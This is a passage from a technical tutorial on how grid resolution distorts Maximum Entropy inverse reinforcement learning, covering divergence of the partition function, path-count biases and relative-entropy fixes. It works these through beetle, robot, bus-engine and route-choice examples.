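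Splitting the lane into shorter cells is harmless because it adds points along an existing path, but splitting it into two parallel rows, with moves between them, adds a choice at every step.

Adding paths can also be harmless if it multiplies the routes being compared by the same factor. For example, if every segment of a network becomes two parallel tracks, a route with k segments becomes 2ᵏ routes. Two ten-segment routes each become 1,024 routes, so their relative probability doesn't change. But an 11-segment route becomes 2,048 routes, so its probability doubles relative to a ten-segment route. Refining a grid on an open floor has a similar effect when moves are limited to adjacent cells, because longer routes offer more places to deviate.

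### When the sum over paths is infinite

The robot in the square could move only right or up, but on an ordinary grid it can go in circles, so there are infinitely many paths to the goal. The backward recursion then has no natural order for processing the states, because each cell's value depends on its neighbours' values and vice versa. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) instead treats the values as the solution of a system of equations.

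Let B be the matrix whose entry for two non-goal states s and s′ is exp(−c(s, s′)), or zero if no step connects them. Let b be the vector of exp(−cost) for steps directly to the goal, and let z be the vector of values Z(s). The recursion becomes

z = Bz + b, and substituting it into itself gives z = b + Bb + B²b + B³b + …

The term Bᵏb is the total weight of the paths that reach the goal in k + 1 steps. Suppose each non-goal state can be reached from every other and at least one leads to the goal in a single step. Over many steps, the total weight then changes by an average factor of λ per step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of B. The sum of these terms over all k is finite if λ is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

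Barnes and colleagues prove this condition for MaxEnt IRL on graphs with a goal. They explain it as a race between two effects. There are more paths with n + 1 steps than with n, but each is less probable on average, and Z is finite only if the probability per path falls faster than the number of paths rises. (Their main text describes the trouble as starting when the eigenvalue drops below 1, but the proof shows that it starts above 1.)

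Even a tiny network can fail the condition. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) gives an example with three states and a destination. The traveller can go back and forth between s₀ and either s₁ or s₂, and can reach the destination from s₁ or s₂. If every step costs c, the largest eigenvalue is √2·e⁻ᶜ, so Z is finite only if c is above ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35. At c = 0.5, Z at s₀ is about 2.8.

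At c = 0.3 the sum is infinite, but the equation z = Bz + b still has a solution, in which the value at s₀ is −11.2. Software that solves the linear system directly returns this number without an error message. A sum of exponentials can't be negative, so analysts who use such software should at least check the signs, and preferably the eigenvalue.

On a uniform grid with K moves per cell and a reward of −c per step, there are about Kᵏ paths with k steps, each with weight e⁻ᶜᵏ. Each extra step multiplies their total weight by about Ke⁻ᶜ, so the sum over all path lengths is finite only if c exceeds log K. This threshold is log 4 ≈ 1.39 for four moves and log 8 ≈ 2.08 for eight moves with equal rewards.

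Refinement lowers the cost per step if the cost per metre stays fixed. At a cost of 2 per metre, a step across a cell of width h costs 2h, and with four moves Z is infinite when h is below log 4/2 = 0.69 m. With eight moves and true diagonal lengths, the condition for a finite Z is

4 exp(−2h) + 4 exp(−2√2h) < 1,

which fails below about 0.89 m. Adding diagonals makes distances more accurate, but it also makes Z diverge at a coarser resolution. A higher cost per metre only moves the threshold to smaller cells. With four moves and 10 cm cells, for example, the cost has to exceed 13.9 per metre.

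These thresholds are for large floors. Walls reduce the number of paths slightly, because a cell next to a wall has fewer moves. In a square room of N by N cells, the number of paths grows by a factor of 4 cos(π/(N + 1)) per step instead of 4. In a 10 m room with a cost of 2 per metre and the goal in a corner, λ is 0.94 with 14 cells per side and 1.03 with 15, so adding one row and one column makes Z infinite.

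The model's paths become implausible before Z diverges. Suppose a robot in a long corridor can step towards the goal or away from it, again with a reward of −2 per metre. Let x = exp(−2h) be the weight of one step and g the total weight of all paths that bring the robot one cell closer to the goal. The robot either steps forward at once or steps back and then has to advance two cells, so g = x + xg². Solving for g and differentiating log g with respect to log x gives the average distance walked per metre of progress, 1/√(1 − 4x²).

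The modelled robot walks 1.04 m for every metre it advances with 1 m cells, 1.48 m with 0.5 m cells, 2.28 m with 0.4 m cells, and 8.6 m with 0.35 m cells. Z becomes infinite when the cells are smaller than 0.347 m. A finite Z is therefore only a minimum requirement, and an analyst should also compare the modelled path lengths with the demonstrated ones.

### What happens during a fit

Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that Z can diverge for paths of unlimited length even if every state has a negative reward. They added that the weights a fit converges to must give a finite Z if the demonstrators reach the goal in a finite number of steps. If distance is the only feature on a large open floor with four moves, the fitted penalty per step can therefore never be below 1.39, whatever the demonstrators did.

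However, an optimiser can try weights during its search that make Z infinite. Transport researchers have studied this problem in recursive logit models, which describe a traveller's route as a series of choices between road links. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) showed that such a model is equivalent to a single choice among infinitely many complete routes, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their utility. This is the MaxEnt path distribution in different terminology, and the value equations are the same.

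*Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) reports that the equations may have no valid solution at intermediate parameters, even when they have one at both the initial and the true parameters. Many earlier studies tried to avoid this by using only attributes that make a road less attractive, such as travel time, and by adding a large penalty for U-turns. Oyama reports that the equations can fail even when all attributes are of this kind, which agrees with the thresholds above.

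A U-turn penalty lowers the cell size below which Z diverges, but doesn't eliminate this threshold. On a four-move grid, banning U-turns entirely still leaves three moves per step, so with a distance penalty of 2 per metre, Z diverges for cells smaller than (log 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 m.

Barnes and colleagues saw the same problem with Google Maps data. Some of their MaxEnt fits failed to converge or had large spikes in the loss, usually when rewards came close to zero. They managed this by carefully choosing initial weights, learning rates and stopping conditions.

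They also prove that, when costs are linear in the features, the weights with a finite Z form a convex set, so any point on the straight line between two such choices of weights also gives a finite Z. An optimiser that starts with high costs can therefore reach the best weights without leaving the set, although too long a step can still land outside it.

The largest eigenvalue of B can take a lot of computation to find for a large graph, but it is never larger than the largest row sum of B. Z is therefore finite if, for every state, the sum of exp(−cost) over the moves from that state is below 1. Oyama reports that Mai and Frejinger proved a similar condition for recursive logit models in *Undiscounted Recursive Path Choice Models* (2022).

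This check is stricter than necessary. In the three-state example, it guarantees a finite Z only for costs above log 2 ≈ 0.69, although any cost above 0.35 is enough. On a large uniform grid, the two conditions are almost the same.

Even below the threshold, the recursion converges slowly when λ is close to 1, because each sweep multiplies the error by about λ. In the 10 m room with 14 cells per side, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 215 sweeps. The computed values are finite after any fixed number of sweeps, so an analyst who stops there can miss an infinite Z. Doubling the number of sweeps would reveal it, because the values would keep growing.

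### Limiting the paths

One way to keep Z finite is to exclude most paths, as the taxi study did. The probabilities then depend on which routes the analyst includes. Barnes and colleagues decided against considering only the five or so routes a mapping service suggests, because these often didn't include the route the traveller took.

Oyama's model instead limits the number of steps in a path. It replaces each place with a set of states, one for each number of steps taken so far, and removes any state from which the traveller can't reach the destination in the steps that remain. Because no path can exceed the limit, the recursion finishes after a known number of steps and Z is finite for any weights.

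In tests with simulated travellers, Oyama's method recovered the true parameters from every starting point, while the ordinary model had numerical failures. On a real pedestrian network, the method estimated a positive effect of street greenery, which the ordinary model could not do. Oyama found that the method also fitted and predicted the data better because it excluded routes with long detours or many loops.

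A limit of 30 steps allows 30 m of walking with 1 m cells but only 15 m with 0.5 m cells, so an analyst who refines the grid should increase the limit in proportion to 1/h. Oyama sets the limit from observed routes and points out that it may affect the estimates because it determines which paths the model considers.

Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, use limits such as an arrival deadline or an energy supply. These are physical quantities, so the analyst does not have to change them when the grid resolution changes. The paper reports more stable estimates, particularly in networks with cycles.

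Both types of limit keep the sum finite, but neither corrects the balance between short and long paths. If λ is 1.5, each additional step the limit allows raises the total weight of the longest paths by about half, so most of the probability falls on paths that use nearly all the steps available. The analyst might conclude that the demonstrators prefer long paths, when the result mainly reflects the limit.

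Barnes and colleagues developed another approach, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. It sums over all possible continuations for the next H steps and assumes the traveller takes the best route after that, so its sums are always finite. With H = 10, it predicted routes slightly more accurately than ordinary MaxEnt IRL and trained 70% faster.

In the square-and-lane example, a horizon of ten steps includes the step through the door and nine moves beyond it. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to make those nine moves in any square with at least nine steps per side, so the lane's probability stays at 1/513 as the cells shrink further. The method stops the path count from growing without limit, but it still gives the square almost all the probability. Ten steps also cover a shorter distance on a finer grid, 10 m with 1 m cells and 1 m with 10 cm cells.

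### Paths with the same number of steps

The sum over paths cannot diverge if every path has exactly T steps. With at most K moves per state, there are at most Kᵀ paths from the start, and each contributes a finite term.

Adding a constant k to the cost of every step also has no effect on the probabilities when all paths have T steps. It multiplies both the weight of each path, exp(−cost), and Z by exp(−kT), so the factor cancels. For example, a penalty of log K per step would be essential for paths whose length can vary, but it has no effect on paths of T steps. The fit therefore cannot recover the constant from the demonstrations.

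This requires the constant to apply to every one of the T steps. In many models, T is only an upper limit, because the agent can reach the goal early and wait there until time runs out, and the constant doesn't apply while it waits. The constant affects the probabilities in these models because it applies 12 times to a path that arrives after 12 steps and 20 times to one that arrives after 20.

If the time step and the set of K actions are fixed, refining the grid doesn't change the number of action sequences, which is Kᵀ for paths of T steps. If the agent can move only to adjacent cells, refining the grid increases T, but all paths of the same duration gain the same number of steps. When every cell has K moves, the same number of paths continue from each cell, so no cell becomes more probable just because it has more continuations.

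Even when all paths have the same number of steps, some routes contain more paths than others. Paths through the square and the lane both take 2n steps, but the lane still loses probability as n grows. Fixing the number of steps therefore removes the bias towards longer paths but not the bias towards regions with more choices.

### Uneven connections

Physicists have studied this second bias by removing costs. In an ordinary random walk on a graph, the walker moves to each neighbouring node with equal probability. Burda, Duda and colleagues defined a different walk in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008), in which all paths with the same length and endpoints are equally likely. This is the MaxEnt path distribution with zero cost and a large fixed number of steps, so any bias in it comes only from the graph's connections.

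Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Let λ now be its largest eigenvalue and ψ the corresponding eigenvector, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The walker moves from node i to a neighbour j with probability ψⱼ/(λψᵢ). Multiplying these probabilities along a path of t steps cancels every ψ except those at the two ends, so the path has probability ψ_end/(λᵗψ_start) regardless of the nodes in between. In the long run, the walker is at node i with probability ψᵢ².

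The ordinary random walk and the maximal entropy random walk are identical if every node has the same number of neighbours. But on a large square lattice, removing a few links at random makes them very different. The ordinary walker spends three quarters as much time at a node with three neighbours as at one with four. Burda and colleagues show that the maximal entropy walker eventually spends almost all its time in the largest roughly circular area with no missing links. This happens for any fraction of missing links, however small, if the lattice is large enough.

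Their simplest example is a ladder whose ends are joined to form a loop, with some rungs missing. A node has three moves if it has a rung and two if it doesn't, so paths that stay where no rungs are missing have more continuations. This difference compounds with every step. For a ladder with 500 positions and 10% of its rungs missing, their formula gives about 59 positions for the longest complete stretch. Most of the probability concentrates in that stretch, which differs from the others only in length.

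A later review, *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010), describes the ordinary random walk as maximising entropy locally, at each choice, and the maximal-entropy random walk as maximising it over whole paths. In the maximal-entropy walk, nodes with fewer neighbours than average act like obstacles that repel the walker. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) also notes that this walk concentrates strongly in slightly irregular environments.

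On a MaxEnt IRL grid, walls can produce the same effect. In an empty room of 10 by 10 cells, 36% of the cells touch a wall. If each cell connects only to its neighbours inside the room, an ordinary random walker spends 29% of its time in the cells that touch a wall. In the middle of a long path, the maximum-entropy walker is in one of them only 5.7% of the time. The model has no costs, but an analyst might mistake this difference for an aversion to walls.

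Larger rooms also gain probability over smaller ones. The number of paths grows by a factor of 3.838 per step in a room of 10 by 10 cells and 3.759 in a room of 8 by 8. Over 100 steps, this difference favors the larger room by a factor of eight. For paths that cover the same distance, halving the cell width doubles the number of steps but reduces the factor to 3.3, so a finer grid weakens this distortion.

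The grid's effect on path probabilities does not weaken as cells get smaller if the analyst gives different parts of the floor different sets of moves. Suppose cells in one area connect to eight neighbours and cells elsewhere connect to four. As a group, paths that stay in the eight-neighbour area gain a factor of about two in probability per step, and smaller cells increase this advantage because the same distance takes more steps.

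A common gridworld convention prevents the distortion at walls. The agent can attempt all four moves in every cell, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. If the model counts each blocked move as a separate action, every cell has four actions, and with zero cost the maximal entropy walk becomes an ordinary random walk that visits all cells equally often.

This repair isn't available for road networks and other irregular graphs, because their nodes really do have different numbers of exits. Some recursive logit models instead add a correction, such as the term in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) that depends on the logarithm of the number of exits.

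## Fitting the cost at several resolutions

An analyst can find out how much a grid contributes to a recovered cost by fitting the same behaviour at several resolutions and comparing the results. The comparison should use physical units, such as cost per metre, because cost per step should change with step length. The worked examples below assume unlimited demonstrations, so any change in the fitted cost comes from the grid, not chance.

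### Steps tied to the cells

Suppose a beetle walks along a very long wall towards food. It advances κ = 4.394 m per minute on average, and random wandering adds 1 m² per minute to the variance of its position. An analyst marks the wall every h metres and records each time the beetle reaches a mark next to the last one recorded. Every recorded move is exactly h metres long, forwards or backwards, so there is no rounding error.

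Let y be the beetle's position relative to its last recorded mark. Over a short time dt, the drift lowers the average of exp(−2κy) by a fraction 2κ² dt and the wandering raises it by the same fraction, so the average stays at its initial value of 1. If the beetle reaches the forward mark first with probability p, then

p exp(−2κh) + (1 − p) exp(2κh) = 1, which gives p/(1 − p) = exp(2κh).

The MaxEnt model has a single weight, the cost c of each move. Let g be the total weight of all paths that bring the beetle one mark closer to the food, so that Z is gᵏ when the food is k marks away. The model's probability of a forward move is exp(−c)gᵏ⁻¹/gᵏ = exp(−c)/g, and its probability of a backward move is exp(−c)g. The ratio of the two is 1/g², which matches the beetle's odds if g = exp(−κh). The two probabilities also have to add up to 1, so

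exp(c) = 1/g + g = exp(κh) + exp(−κh), or c = log(2 cosh κh).

| Cell width h | Odds of moving forwards | Cost per move | Cost per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6,561 to 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.5 m | 81 to 1 | 2.21 | 4.42 |
| 0.25 m | 9 to 1 | 1.20 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 m | 2.4 to 1 | 0.79 | 7.87 |
| 0.01 m | 1.09 to 1 | 0.69 | 69.4 |

On coarse grids, exp(−κh) is negligible, so the cost per metre is close to κ. On fine grids, c is approximately log 2 + κ²h²/2, and the cost per metre grows as (log 2)/h. An analyst who compared only the 1 m and 0.5 m fits would see a difference of 0.6% and might wrongly conclude that the cost had converged.

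The log 2 is the threshold log K from the previous section, with K = 2 moves. A beetle that wandered without drift would have a fitted cost of exactly log 2 per move. With 1 cm cells, the real beetle is almost equally likely to make either move, so its fitted cost is only 0.14% above that value. A beetle with twice the drift relative to its wandering would have a cost of 8.79 per metre on the 1 m grid, double the first beetle's. On the 1 cm grid, its cost would be 69.7 per metre, compared with 69.4 for the first beetle. The fine grid therefore makes the beetles harder to tell apart by their fitted costs, although it records their movements in more detail.

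The model reproduces the beetle's probabilities exactly at every resolution, so testing its predictions on the grid where the analyst fitted it can't reveal that the cost depends on h. This dependence is harmless to someone who only wants those predictions, but it causes errors when someone interprets the cost or uses it on another grid. The cost fitted with 1 m cells is 4.39 per metre. Using that cost with 0.25 m cells gives a probability of moving forwards of 87% instead of 90%, and with cells smaller than 0.158 m it makes Z infinite.

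The example defines the beetle's behaviour by drift and wandering, not by a cost, so no value in the table is its true cost. The recorded distance also depends on h. For each metre of progress, the analyst records 1.03 m of movement with 0.5 m cells, 2.4 m with 0.1 m cells and 23 m with 1 cm cells, because smaller cells capture more of the beetle's back-and-forth.

This pattern appears only if the person wanders at every scale. A person usually keeps walking in the same direction for at least a few steps, so a fine grid would record almost no backward moves. The fitted cost per move would then be well above log 2, and would grow without limit if the person never turned back. Noise in the position measurements can add backward moves that the person never made.

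### A fixed time step

The results differ if the analyst fixes the time step and uses the cells only to round measurements. Suppose a robot chooses a sideways correction u once per second at a cost of θu², where the true value of θ is 50 per square metre. Under the MaxEnt model, u has a density proportional to exp(−50u²), so it is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m.

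The analyst divides the range of corrections into cells of width h, with one cell centred on zero, and rounds each correction to the centre of its cell. In the grid model, the cell centred on uᵢ has probability exp(−θuᵢ²)/Z. The analyst chooses θ so that the model's average u² equals that of the rounded data.

| Cell width h | Average u² after rounding | Average u² in the grid model at θ = 50 | Fitted θ |
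|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | 46 |
| 0.2 m | 0.0130 | 0.0086 | 37 |
| 0.5 m | 0.0031 | 0.000007 × 0.25 | 20 |

With 0.1 m cells, the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −0.05 m and 0.05 m. Their variance of h²/12 raises the average u² from 0.0100 to 0.0108. Larger corrections imply a lower cost, so the fitted θ falls to 46.

With 0.5 m cells, 98.8% of the corrections fall in the central cell and round to zero, so the average u² is lower than in the original data. The fitted cost still falls, because a grid model with θ = 50 would put only about seven corrections in a million outside the central cell, far fewer than the 1.2% in the data. The model predicts so few because it uses the density at the centre of the next cell, 0.5 m from zero, while most of the robot's corrections in that cell are near its inner edge, at 0.25 m.

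For small cells, the fitted value is approximately θ/(1 + θh²/6). The error is 3.8 with 0.1 m cells, 1.0 with 0.05 m cells and 0.26 with 0.025 m cells, so halving the cell width cuts the error to about a quarter.

This error vanishes because, once the cells are small, their width h affects Z only through a factor of 1/h per time step, which cancels as n does in Jaynes's crystal. Nothing similar cancels for the beetle, because its paths have different numbers of moves and each move adds another choice between two directions.

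Using the average u² from the original measurements improves the result at cell widths of 0.1 m and 0.2 m, where the fits give 50 and 45, but worsens it at 0.5 m, where the fit gives 15. It is more reliable to give each cell the integral of exp(−θu²) over its width instead of the value at its centre. The model then describes the rounded data exactly, and the fit returns 50 at all three widths.

With a limited sample, removing the remaining rounding error may not be worthwhile. The standard error of θ from N recorded corrections is about θ√(2/N). For 100 corrections this is 7, larger than the rounding error of 4 from 0.1 m cells.

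The description of the beetle's behaviour is also stable when the analyst records it at fixed time intervals. Over 0.1 minutes, the beetle's displacement u is normally distributed with a mean of 0.44 m and a variance of 0.1 m², so the logarithm of its density is −5u² + 4.39u plus a constant. A fit with separate weights on u² and on progress therefore gives a reward of 4.39 per metre of progress. Rounding to 0.5 m cells changes this reward to about 3.64, compared with 4.18 for 0.25 m cells, 4.36 for 0.1 m cells and 4.39 for 1 cm cells. The reward approaches κ as the cells shrink, whereas the cost per metre in the first table moved further from it.

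Fixing the time step removes the cost's growing dependence on the cells, but the cost still depends on the time step. The weight on u² is 1/(2Δt), which is 5 for a step of 0.1 minutes and 50 for a step of 0.01 minutes. An analyst who changes the cell width and the time step together can't tell which of them changed the cost.

### The cost of one route relative to another

An analyst may care less about the total cost than about which places people prefer. The square and the lane from the previous section show that the grid can distort estimates of these preferences too. Both routes are 16 m long, and the square has C(2n, n) paths when each side is n steps long. Let q be an extra cost for taking the square. The total weight of the paths through the square is C(2n, n)exp(−q) times the weight of the lane. If people use the two routes equally often, the ratio of the weights is 1 and q = log C(2n,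 n). If 90% of them use the square, the ratio is 9 and q is lower by log 9 = 2.20.

| Cell width | Steps per side (n) | Extra cost if 50% use the square | Extra cost if 90% use the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1 | 0.69 | −1.50 |
| 4 m | 2 | 1.79 | −0.41 |
| 2 m | 4 | 4.25 | 2.05 |
| 1 m | 8 | 9.46 | 7.27 |

The last column changes sign. Nine out of ten people choose the square, and the fits with 8 m and 4 m cells imply that people prefer it. The fits with cells of 2 m or smaller imply that the same people dislike it, because the model would otherwise predict that even more of them use the square. If the square has carpet and the lane doesn't, the analyst could report that people like carpet or that they avoid it, depending on the grid.

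In this example, grid resolution does not affect comparisons between groups of people. On every grid, the extra cost is 2.20 lower for the group with 90% in the square than for the group with 50%, because both fits contain the same path count, which cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other. In other models, the difference can change with resolution. The difference between the two beetles, for example, shrank from 4.39 per metre on the 1 m grid to 0.29 on the 1 cm grid.

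An extra cost fitted for one grid and room is also wrong for others. With 1 m cells and equal use, the extra cost of the square is 9.46. If this value is kept but the cells are reduced to 0.5 m, the model predicts that 46,704 people will cross the square for every person who takes the lane. Keeping the 1 m cells but moving to a square with 4 m sides causes a smaller error. The extra cost is 0.59 per metre over the 16 m path across the original square, which gives 4.73 for the 8 m path across the smaller one. The smaller square has 70 paths, so the model predicts that 38% of people, rather than 50%, will use it.

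### Telling the two effects apart

Three fits, halving the cell width each time, usually show whether the fitted cost is settling. In the rounding example, θ rises by 2.8 when the cell width is reduced from 0.1 m to 0.05 m, and by another 0.8 when it is reduced to 0.025 m. The beetle's cost per metre rises by 0.02 when the cell width is reduced from 1 m to 0.5 m, and by another 0.40 when it is reduced to 0.25 m. On very fine grids, each halving roughly doubles the beetle's cost per metre.

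If the changes shrink to about a quarter each time, the analyst can estimate the limit by adding a third of the last change to the last value. Fitting the robot's corrections gives 46.15 at 0.1 m and 48.98 at 0.05 m, so the estimated limit is 49.9. This extrapolation would be meaningless for the beetle, whose cost has no limit.

In a model with adjacent moves, smaller cells sharpen outlines but also add paths. These effects may offset each other over a middle range of cell widths, leaving the fitted cost nearly unchanged even if both are large. It's therefore worth including at least one grid much finer than the one the analyst plans to use.

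### Bus engines with 45, 90 and 175 cells

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), an economics paper, ran a comparison of this kind on real decisions two decades before MaxEnt IRL. It studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses to infer how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one.

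Rust's model is close to maximum causal entropy IRL. It adds a random cost to each option that Zurcher can see but the researcher cannot. Rust assumed that these costs follow an extreme value distribution, which makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. The values follow the same recursion as the causal model in the first section, with a discount factor that makes future costs count slightly less. Researchers have since used the approach explicitly for IRL. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) reports that an algorithm from this tradition recovered rewards on a small grid world about as accurately as MaxEnt IRL and converged much faster.

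The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last engine replacement. To compute the values, Rust divided this mileage into 90 cells of 5,000 miles and later repeated the fit with 175 cells of 2,571 miles. The operating cost is proportional to the cell number, with a slope estimated in the fit. The estimates for the three groups of newer buses, with 3,864 monthly observations, were as follows.

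| | 90 cells | 175 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | 11.727 | 11.726 |
| Slope of operating cost per cell | 0.004826 | 0.002457 |
| Slope per 1,000 miles | 0.000965 | 0.000956 |

The slope per cell almost halved, as it should with cells about half as wide. The slope per 1,000 miles fell by only 1%. The replacement cost hardly changed, because Zurcher pays it once per engine however many cells the mileage is divided into. Rust also tried 45 cells, which nearly doubled the slope per cell and again left the replacement cost almost unchanged.

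These costs have no natural unit, but Rust knew that a replacement cost $9,499 on average for these buses. If we scale the fitted replacement cost to that amount, the monthly operating cost rises by $0.78 per 1,000 miles with 90 cells and by $0.77 with 175. The standard error of the slope is 37% of its value, far larger than the difference between the two grids. But both fits use the same records, so they share most of that uncertainty, and the small difference between them is still informative about the effect of the grid.

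The stability comes from the design, in which each transition takes one month and Zurcher always has two options, regardless of cell size. Cell size affects only how accurately the model describes mileage. In the fitted 90-cell model, a bus stays in the same cell with probability 0.30, moves up one cell with probability 0.69 and moves up two with probability 0.01, which implies an average of about 3,550 miles per month. The 175-cell model implies almost the same average, 3,540 miles, but the standard deviation falls from about 2,380 miles to 1,720, which is consistent with less spread from rounding.

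The log-likelihood fell from −2,708 to −3,994 on the finer grid, even though Rust found that the two grids fitted the data almost equally well. Much of the likelihood comes from predicting the next mileage cell, and smaller cells leave more outcomes to predict. Comparing log-likelihoods across grids is therefore not a fair way to choose a resolution. The statistic for testing whether the newer and older buses have the same parameters rose from 85 to 238, and Rust attributes nearly all of the increase to the finer grid's ability to distinguish their mileage distributions. The statistic for testing whether Zurcher ignores future costs, which depends mainly on the replacement decisions, was 4.76 on one grid and 4.72 on the other.

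Rust concludes that the choice of grid had essentially no effect on the inferences. This is convincing for a single state variable, a fixed time step and a cost that rises linearly, but it does not apply to a floor plan where each smaller cell adds another choice of direction.

### A continuous grid world at three resolutions

Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared three resolutions in a simulation where they knew the reward. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in one of four directions within a unit square, plus a random displacement of up to 0.1 in each dimension. The reward is 1 in the top right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Dong and Wang divided the square into 100, 400 or 900 cells and estimated the transition probabilities by simulating every action 1,000 times from every cell.

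They also replaced the best action with a bad one in up to four cells, which they call noisy states. The table gives the average absolute difference per cell between the true and estimated reward.

| Grid | 0 noisy states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.096 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.101 | 0.107 |

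The finer grids give smaller errors in every column, but this is not evidence about MaxEnt IRL. Dong and Wang use a set of linear conditions to look for a reward under which a policy close to the observed one is optimal. Their method has no distribution over paths and no Z, so the number of paths cannot influence the result. The actions also cover the same distance on every grid, crossing two, four or six cells, so the design resembles the fixed-time-step example more than the beetle example.

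The estimated reward is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, and the number of bumps also rose as the grid became finer, from 25 to 100 and then to 225. This allowed the finer grids to represent a small rewarded corner more accurately. The share of noisy states also changed, because four noisy states make up 4% of the coarsest grid but only 0.4% of the finest. Dong and Wang give this drop in noise as the main reason for the improvement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the error also halves in the first column, where there is no noise.

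The researchers also redefine the true reward on each grid, as a list of 100, 400 or 900 values, so each estimate has a different target. Here the rewarded corner consists of whole cells on all three grids, so the reward at each point stays the same. If the region were curved or its edges cut through cells, the reward at some points would change with the resolution, and that change would cause part of the measured difference between grids.

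Estimating zero reward everywhere would give an average error of 0.04, half the best value in the table, because the rewarded corner covers 4% of the square. Dong and Wang's plots show that their estimates have roughly the right shape, unlike an estimate of zero. Their optimality conditions still hold if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, so the absolute error partly measures how the method sets the reward's scale.

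### How much direct evidence there is

Few published studies of MaxEnt IRL seem to vary the state grid while keeping everything else the same. The closest is a pendulum study by Stocking and colleagues, which inferred a forbidden region rather than cost weights. They kept the same 100 candidate regions while changing the number of state cells, so results from different grids were directly comparable. This approach would also suit a study of costs. They also recommend candidates of equal size, because a larger region can account for more of the demonstrators' deviations from the best path and tends to look more probable for that reason alone.

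Other experiments change the resolution of the reward instead of the resolution of the states. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) groups the squares of a grid world into larger blocks and gives each block its own reward. It reports very similar results with bigger blocks in a footnote but gives no figures. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid of 16 by 16 states with 64 blocks of four. It varies the number of iterations, the number of unlabelled trajectories and two settings of the algorithm, but not the grid. Keeping the 64 blocks and dividing each one into more states would test the effect of state resolution directly.

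The forward problem, in which the cost is known, offers some indirect evidence. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies agents that seek varied behaviour and track their beliefs as probabilities. Reducing the belief grid's spacing from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplied the number of belief combinations by about 100 but barely changed the computed values in the three states examined. This agrees with the rounding example, because a finer belief grid describes the agent's information more precisely without giving the agent more places to go.

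*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a small error in the transition probabilities can reverse which behaviour a recovered reward favours. The result concerns rewards that depend on the next state. Two such rewards can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities because each action has the same average reward under both. If the probabilities change for just one action in one state, one reward can favour taking that action as often as possible and the other as rarely as possible. Changing the cell width usually alters transitions throughout the grid. However, the proof constructs rewards for which the effect is extreme, so it does not show how often the reversal happens with the rewards analysts actually fit.

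## Measuring entropy against a reference distribution

Plain MaxEnt IRL counts every path once, so a region's total weight grows when a finer grid divides it into more paths. An analyst can instead give each path a reference probability. The fit then minimizes relative entropy to this reference distribution, instead of maximizing entropy, while still matching the demonstrated features. When refinement splits one path into many, the new paths can share the old path's reference probability, so their combined weight need not grow.

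### Paths with reference probabilities

Let Q(ζ) be the reference probability of path ζ. The quantity to minimise is Σ P(ζ) log(P(ζ)/Q(ζ)), with the same constraints as before on the average features and the total probability. The same steps as in the first section then give

P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(−θ·f(ζ)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(ζ) exp(−θ·f(ζ)).

Z is now the average of exp(−cost) over paths drawn from Q. If the reference probabilities add up to 1 and no path has a negative cost, Z can't exceed 1. Plain MaxEnt IRL on a deterministic grid sets Q(ζ) = 1 for every path. Z could diverge there because the total of Q is infinite when there are infinitely many paths. Snoswell and colleagues point out that relative entropy IRL, which estimates Z from sampled trajectories, is the same model with a different Q.

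For the beetle from the previous section, the reference can be a beetle that moves to the next mark forwards or backwards with probability ½ each. The total weight of the paths that advance one mark is now g = ½ exp(−c)(1 + g²). The recorded moves still require g = exp(−κh), so exp(c) = cosh κh and the recovered cost is c = log cosh κh. The reference's probabilities of ½ now account for the log 2 that dominated the cost in the plain fit on fine grids.

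A beetle that only wandered, with a variance of 1 m² per minute, would take h² minutes on average to reach a neighbouring mark, so dividing c by h² gives a cost per minute.

| Cell width h | Average time per move without drift | Cost per move | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 min | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 min | 1.52 | 6.07 |
| 0.25 m | 0.0625 min | 0.511 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 m | 0.01 min | 0.0936 | 9.36 |
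| 0.01 m | 0.0001 min | 0.000965 | 9.65 |

The cost per minute approaches κ²/2 = 9.65, whereas the plain cost per metre grew without limit. Fits on the fine grid also differ clearly between beetles again. For a beetle with twice the drift, the 1 cm grid gives 38.6 per minute, four times the first beetle's cost, whereas the plain fits for the two beetles on that grid differed by less than 1%.

The remaining error on coarse grids comes from basing every move's cost on the average duration, when some moves take much longer than others. If the cost is q per minute of actual time, a move contributes the average of exp(−q × duration), which is 1/cosh(h√(2q)) for undirected wandering. Replacing exp(−c) with this average gives q = κ²/2 at every cell width.

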